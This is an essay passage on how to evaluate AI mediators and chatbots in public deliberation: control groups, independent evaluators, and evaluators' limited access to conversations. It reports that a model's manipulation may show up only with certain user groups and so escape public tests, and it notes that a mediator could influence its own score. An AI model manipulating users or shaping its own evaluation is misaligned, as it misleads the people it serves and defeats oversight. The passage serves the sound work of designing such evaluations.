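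Untreated control groups can also guard against false alarms. In DeliberationBench, the spread of opinions grew significantly after the conversations, but not significantly more than it did in the travel group. Without that group, the growth would have looked like stronger evidence that chatbots drive people's opinions apart. A control group helps establish that the system had an effect, but the evaluator still has to find out whether the effect was good, since someone who changed their mind because of a lie differs from the control group just as much as someone who learned a relevant fact.

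The remaining protection requires an evaluator that the system cannot influence, as the simulator was in the shop. Enríquez and colleagues ask developers to submit their deliberation platforms to independent evaluation. For an AI mediator, an outside body would need to recruit the participants, choose the questions and hold the contact details for the retest. A mediator that did any of these jobs could affect its own score.

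Independent evaluators may lack access to the conversations they need. Williams and colleagues point out that the manipulation they found may appear only with the kinds of users included in the model's training, and usually only the developer has those conversations. An outside body that relies on public tests will probably miss the manipulation, and one that relies on the developer's records has to trust that they are complete. An outside body could partly avoid these problems by enrolling its own participants on the live service without telling the developer who they are.
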